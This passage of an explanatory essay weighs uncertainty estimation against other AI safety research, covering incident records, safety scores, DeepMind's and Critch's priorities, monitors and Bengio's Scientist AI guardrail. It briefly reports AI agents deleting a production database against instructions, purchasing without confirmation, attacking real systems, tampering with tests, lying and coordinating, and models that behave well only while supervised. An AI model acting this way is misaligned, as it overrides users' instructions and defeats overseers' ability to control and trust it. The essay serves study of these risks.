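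News reports also seldom contain enough detail to establish a cause. Rabanser and colleagues mention three well-known cases. Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The Replit deletion could have resulted from a misunderstood instruction, from training that rewarded finishing the task by any means, or from a mistake that would not recur on a second attempt. To tell these apart, investigators would need the agent's full log and a way to rerun the agent. Anthropic had both when it investigated the 2026 cybersecurity tests, but still changed its first explanation.

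### Rare, severe and unreported failures

Common failures need not be the ones that matter most, because failures differ greatly in the harm they do. Rabanser and colleagues therefore combine frequency and severity into a safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose one customer-service agent makes a small billing mistake in 20% of its tasks, with a severity of 0.25, and another exposes private data in 5%, with a severity of 1. Both score 0.95. But a leak can cost a company more than four times as much as a small billing mistake, in which case the second agent does more damage despite having fewer violations.

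In the actual tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe ones were rare. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. A test of this size can also miss them altogether. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. If an agent does something disastrous once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is

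1 − 0.999¹³⁰ ≈ 12%

so the test will probably find nothing. A company that uses the agent for 100,000 tasks should expect about 100 such events.

Under-reporting distorts the picture further. The next table uses invented numbers for 1,000 failures in a large organisation.

| Kind of failure | Actual number | Share that somebody notices and reports | Number in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops working | 100 | 95% | 95 |
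| Confident wrong answers | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Decisions based on a wrong target | 500 | 1% | 5 |

Stoppages account for 10% of the failures but 68% of those recorded. An organisation that set its priorities by the record would spend most of its money on the least common problem. The reporting rates are invented, but it is plausible that real records also overstate stoppages. People notice when a system stops, whereas the hospitals that ranked patients by predicted cost had no reason to think anything was wrong.

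Even failures that affect many users can go unnoticed inside the company responsible. Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*, observes that model quality is hard to monitor, and that many incidents are therefore first discovered in public. A rise in reported incidents may mean that systems are failing more often, more people are using them, or journalists are paying closer attention.

### What incident records omit about confidence

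Incident reports seldom include the system's confidence score at the time of the failure, so readers usually cannot tell from them whether the score would have prevented the incident. Many systems do not compute a score, and those that do may not store it.

Even confidence scores for every incident would not be enough to tell whether a threshold could separate failures from successes, because a record of incidents contains only failures. Suppose confidence was low in 80% of the failures. If it was also low in 80% of the successful cases, a threshold that flagged those failures would flag successes at the same rate, and the score would be useless.

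A working threshold also changes which failures are recorded. In the earlier example, the calibrated model hands every case below 90% confidence to a person, and its 45 remaining mistakes all have a confidence of 95%. An analyst who saw only those might conclude that the confidence score never helps catch mistakes, although the handovers prevented 40 others.

Experiments avoid these problems by recording confidence for successes as well. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence at the end of each run. The ratings matched actual success rates better in recent models, especially Claude models, than in older ones. They also generally became better at separating successes from failures on the customer-service tasks, but not on the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. A company could collect the same information in deployment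 by storing a confidence score for every case and having people check a random sample of the results, including those that drew no complaints.

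## The arguments over where safety research should go

Researchers who agree about every experiment on confidence scores can still disagree about how much effort to put into improving the scores. A grant could instead fund work on changed inputs, wrong targets or wrongly learned goals. The best choice depends on how serious each failure is, who else is working on it and how likely the research is to succeed.

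### The case for moving on

The argument for giving uncertainty estimation less weight has three premises:

1. A confidence score registers only errors against the target that developers trained the system toward.
2. The gravest failures are not errors of that kind.
3. Companies already have good reason to pay for reliability, so safety researchers should work on problems that companies would neglect.

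When a model predicts a proxy, its uncertainty score doesn't measure how well the proxy matches the quantity that matters. For example, a forecast of a patient's medical bills can be exact and still leave the patient's need for care unknown.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, includes a version of the claim about grave failures. It sorts risks into four areas. In misuse, a user wants to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend. In mistakes, the AI causes such harm unknowingly. Structural risks arise from interactions between many people and systems, with no single one at fault.

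The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes it very unlikely that human mistakes cause severe harm, and should work about as well for AI. For example, an AI that runs a power grid might overload a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. The resulting power cut would be far below the plan's threshold of significant harm to humanity. Confidence scores are mainly a defence against mistakes, so they rank low under these priorities.

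Critch (2020) rated ten research areas by how much they help existential safety, which he defines as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity at least as bad, morally, as extinction. Robustness to changed inputs scored 1 out of 10, while interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and accountability each scored 8. He also rated how neglected each area was. Robustness fell from 5 in 2015 to 3 in 2020, and he forecast a 1 for 2030, reasoning that technology companies cannot roll out AI products that break when conditions change. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. Uncertainty estimation is not among his ten areas, but the same commercial argument applies to it.

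### How well the premises hold

The premise holds for ordinary confidence scores, which reflect only errors against the training target. But developers can train or instruct a system to estimate something else. Matsnev's agents, for instance, gave a separate score for how incomplete a request seemed. The premise therefore supports choosing the estimated quantity carefully, and it counts only against uncertainty estimation that assumes the training target is the right one. A better quantity usually requires better data, though. Once a hospital has measured its patients' health, it can train on health instead of cost, and most of the problem disappears without any estimate of uncertainty.

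The claim that the most serious failures lie elsewhere is harder to assess, because DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes does not separate the failures that a confidence score misses from those it catches. Shah, Irpan and colleagues classify a harmful output as misalignment if the AI "knows" why it is harmful, and they use the word broadly. An AI counts as knowing the reason if it lies in the model or its training, even if the AI could not state it, so bias against minority loan applicants is misalignment. In a mistake, the reason lies in the outside world. Their example is an AI that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. Nothing in the conversation would lower the AI's confidence in the joke, just as a model is equally confident about identical patient records from two clinics with different disease rates.

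They also name two settings in which a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. An AI doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. In military use, competition could lead governments to deploy AI even though the stakes are extreme. A warning that the AI is uncertain would be valuable in both settings.

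The same DeepMind plan excludes mistakes but keeps uncertainty estimation as a tool against misalignment. Shah, Irpan and colleagues write that training and monitoring benefit from models that maintain uncertainty and "may even require" them. During training, uncertainty can show which new examples are worth labelling. In monitoring, a system that uses little compute can pass unclear cases to a more capable one that uses more. Suppose a million actions include 100 harmful ones, and the more capable monitor has time to check 10,000. A random selection would include about one harmful action, while a score that ranked all the harmful actions in the top 1% would include all 100.

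The serious incidents of 2026 mostly support the premise. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Yoshua Bengio hypothesizes that they result from how developers train models. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding behaviour that scores well, so he thinks incidents could become more severe unless training changes. Claude Mythos 5's attack on real systems fits this explanation only partly, because the model was also mistaken about its surroundings. Even so, better calibration alone would probably not have stopped the attack.

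There is good evidence that companies pay for some kinds of reliability. On the factual test that deducts a point for each wrong answer, the best score rose from just above zero to 67 in about a year. But a company gains from reliability mainly when customers notice it. A hospital that never checks a sepsis model's alarms against diagnoses has little reason to demand a better model, and its patients do not choose the software.

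Money does not guarantee a solution either. In a survey of open problems in AI safety, Hendrycks and a co-author (2022) noted that Tesla had collected petabytes of driving data without solving robustness. Four years later, the company still had trouble detecting pets at night.

Critch's ratings also do not support simply shifting research from uncertainty to targets. He gave preference learning, which tries to infer what a user wants, the same 1 out of 10 as robustness, and forecast that it would not be neglected at all by 2030. He worries most about the effects of many institutions using many AI systems, and thinks that aligning one system with one person will not be enough. Someone who followed his ratings would therefore move money from robustness and preference learning to interpretability and accountability.

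He still sees educational value in robustness research because AI operates at such a large scale. To be just 55% sure that a million operations will all be safe, you have to be about 99.99994% sure of each. A thousand safe trials cannot establish that, especially if conditions change afterwards.

### The case for keeping uncertainty central

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for more uncertainty research in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. They gave two chatbots a text formula for sulfuric acid and asked whether the compound's official name was "osmium tetroxide". Both answered yes, Bing Chat with 100% confidence and Llama 2 70B with 90%.

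Their remedy is to use Bayes' rule to compute a distribution over the parameter settings θ from the training data D:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D)

p(θ) represents what the developers assumed before seeing the data. As with an ensemble, the model can pass a case to an expert when plausible settings disagree on it. The distribution can also help researchers choose which examples to label next and learn more from small datasets.

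Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation usually takes too much computation. Common approximations that need less computation describe only one cluster of the settings that fit the data, and researchers don't yet know whether any computationally practical method can beat an ensemble. Bayesian researchers later debated what role their methods should have in modern AI at a November 2024 seminar, which Fortuin summarises.

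Uncertainty estimation takes the training data as given, so the argument for it is strong when errors come from too little data but weak when the model was trained on the wrong target.

Bengio accepts that the worst failures come from the goals that models acquire, yet he wants probability estimates to play a larger part. His proposal, Scientist AI, is a system with no goals of its own that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the current version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It has three stages:

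- Software rewrites the training sources as statements about who said what. "This drug is safe" becomes "the manufacturer claimed on this date that the drug is safe". The system should then treat goals and falsehoods in the text as evidence to explain, and not as something to imitate.
- A model called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability of a statement given all of this evidence. Its training never rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer, so it has no incentive to influence people.
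- A guardrail checks each proposed action or answer. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the action goes ahead and if the system abstains.

The guardrail blocks the action if

log(odds of harm if it acts) − log(odds of harm if it abstains) > α

where α is a limit that the developers choose. With α = log 5, it blocks anything that makes the odds of harm more than five times as high as abstaining would. The table applies this to invented cases.

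| Action | Chance of harm if it acts | Chance of harm if it abstains | Ratio of odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an unfamiliar command on a working hospital server | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | Blocked |
| Run the same command on a server that is failing | 2% | 1% | 2 | Allowed |
| Try a drastic repair in an emergency | 60% | 30% | 3.5 | Allowed |

The comparison with abstaining is useful because doing nothing can also be dangerous. But a limit on the ratio alone permits the drastic repair, which adds 30 percentage points of risk, and blocks the command on the working server, which adds about 2 points. Developers might also want to limit the added risk.

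Unlike an ordinary confidence score, this estimate concerns harm rather than success at the task. Even if a coding agent assigns a 99% probability to passing a test by tampering with it, the guardrail could still stop the agent. But someone has to specify the harm first, and the Predictor has to detect it.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous despite its guardrail. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible Predictors do so and that training does not favour those few. The proof compares the Predictor with the best estimate the data allow, and the data may lack evidence of a hazard. It does not cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The paper also lists requirements for the software that rewrites the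 sources but gives no finished algorithm for it.

Scientist AI has nevertheless attracted considerable support. Bengio launched LawZero, which is developing it, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to $300 million to speed up the work, as Fortin (2026) reports in *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu'à 300 M$ sur l'IA de Yoshua Bengio*. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the intended product as an AI that monitors, evaluates and blocks the models a company already runs.

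Another argument for uncertainty research is that the tests and monitors used to judge models need uncertainty estimates too. In 2026, a doctoral student who works on Bayesian deep learning complained that safety researchers study how well models estimate their own uncertainty but neglect the uncertainty of these evaluators. A monitor's verdict that a model is safe may be worth little in cases unlike those the monitor was trained on. The complaint overstates the neglect, because several groups have measured the errors of reward models and language-model judges, but most evaluations do not report how unreliable their verdicts are. Better uncertainty estimates would solve only part of the problem, because they would not reveal errors that evaluators share.

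Even a good internal estimate of uncertainty can mislead people when the model puts it into words. *Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that people read a chatbot's "probably" as a statement of belief, although training on human preferences shaped that wording. If so, research on uncertainty would also have to cover how models express it and how people interpret it.

### Positions in between

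Hendrycks and his co-author divide the field into narrower research areas and score each from one to three on its importance, how neglected it is and how easy it is to make progress.

| Research area | Importance | Neglect | Ease of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration and understandable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Robustness to adversaries | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
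| Preventing models from seeking power | 3 | 3 | 2 |

One argument for calibration compares it to the dials in a chemical plant. Operators who cannot trust the dials will ignore them, even when they show real danger. Calibration gets a lower rating than anomaly detection, which looks for anything unusual and might therefore reveal a model that is gaming its proxy, a malicious user or a new pathogen. An objection to anomaly detection is that an alarm may come too late if a dangerous AI is already out of control. The detectors available so far are also much weaker than these uses require.

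Hendrycks and his co-author give robustness to adversaries the highest rating for importance, which seems to contradict Critch's 1 out of 10. Much of the difference comes from what each rating covers. Critch was considering products whose surroundings change. Hendrycks and his co-author were considering an AI that maximises a learned measure of human values and finds inputs that the measure wrongly scores highly, so making the measure robust is part of keeping the AI from pursuing the wrong target.

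Plaut argues that many safety failures are misgeneralisation, meaning wrong behaviour under distribution shift. He reasons that developers would be unlikely to deploy a system that did harm in training, so if it does harm later, something has probably changed. He applies this even to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while people supervise it, because going from supervised to unsupervised is a distribution shift. This is why he is interested in agents that ask for help or fall back on a safe action.

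The argument explains why the failure appears late, but it doesn't show that the model will be uncertain, since a deceptive model may be quite confident that nobody is watching. Plaut also excludes failures that were already present in training, harm from interactions between individually safe agents, and most privacy problems. The health algorithm that predicted cost and the sycophantic GPT-4o update are failures of the first kind. Many researchers already design general-purpose detectors, so instead of calling for many more, he prefers to study why existing ones fail in agents and what an agent should do once it is uncertain.

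Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, suggest choosing research by whether a new protection would fail together with the existing ones. Suppose harm occurs only if ten protections all fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If the protections always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one protection.

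Even a small overlap in failures removes most of the benefit. If there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten protections, the chance of harm is at least 1%, a hundred million times the figure for independent failures. A less reliable protection can therefore be better to add. Suppose the existing protection fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 3% chance of harm, compared with 5% for one that fails only 5% of the time but always when the first does.

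Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one were all vulnerable to the same five conditions, including early deception by the model. The only clear weakness they found in Scientist AI was that it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a reason to avoid it. Dung and Mai suggest public funding as a solution. They describe their assessments as exploratory and uncertain.

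If a model is trained on medical bills, its confidence score fails in the same cases as its forecast of patients' need, because both come from the same data, but an audit that measures patients' health does not fail in those cases. By this reasoning, another method of computing confidence from the same model and data is worth less than its benchmark results suggest, and a check that uses separate evidence is worth more.

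### Where the effort goes now

Whether to shift effort also depends on where it goes now. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed AI safety papers found by November 2023 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted images and wrong labels. Papers on adversarial attacks and changing distributions were less common. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", covered systems that resist correction, modify themselves or interfere with their own reward.

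The most common topic was an ordinary reliability problem, which seems to support the case for moving on. But this result depends partly on the search, which required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in a paper's title, abstract or keywords. This favours papers on robust classifiers and misses papers on calibration that use none of these words, unless the authors found them through other papers' references. The categories also don't match the distinction between wrong targets and wrong goals. "System misspecification", for example, includes slow retraining and badly chosen settings.

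The review includes few preprints and no forum posts, though much alignment research appears in those formats, and it predates most of today's agents. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say their review gives a valuable but not exhaustive picture.

Impressions of how much attention uncertainty gets also differ. Hendrycks and his co-author estimated in 2022 that perhaps three times as many people worked on calibration as on anomaly detection. The doctoral student found that current writing on AI safety hardly mentioned uncertainty. Both could be right if calibration is a large field in universities but a small part of what safety groups do. If so, asking safety groups to do less of it would free up few people.

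### Disagreements about facts and about which harms count

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers can test whether a Bayesian method can beat ensembles on large language models with a practical amount of compute, and whether a Predictor's estimates of harm stay accurate for unfamiliar actions. They could also use agents' logs to compare uncertainty before harmful actions with uncertainty before harmless ones. That would show how many serious failures an uncertainty threshold could have stopped, and how many false alarms it would have raised.

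Other disputes are about which harms matter most. Shah, Irpan and colleagues do not count a self-driving car crash as a severe harm, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes too. By the same standard, missed cases of sepsis would not be severe either. Critch likewise treats existential safety as a separate goal from safety in general. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh regard existential risk as important but object to defining the whole field by it, partly because that could exclude people who work on other harms.

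Suppose one project would certainly save 1,000 lives through better medical software, and another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With about 8 billion people alive, the second would save 800 lives on average. Someone who counts only people alive today should choose the medical software, while someone who also counts future generations should probably choose the other project. No experiment on confidence scores could settle whether to count future generations. The one in ten million is a factual estimate, but nobody can measure it precisely. If the true reduction were ten times as large, the second project would save 8,000 lives on average and be the better choice even for someone who counts only the living.
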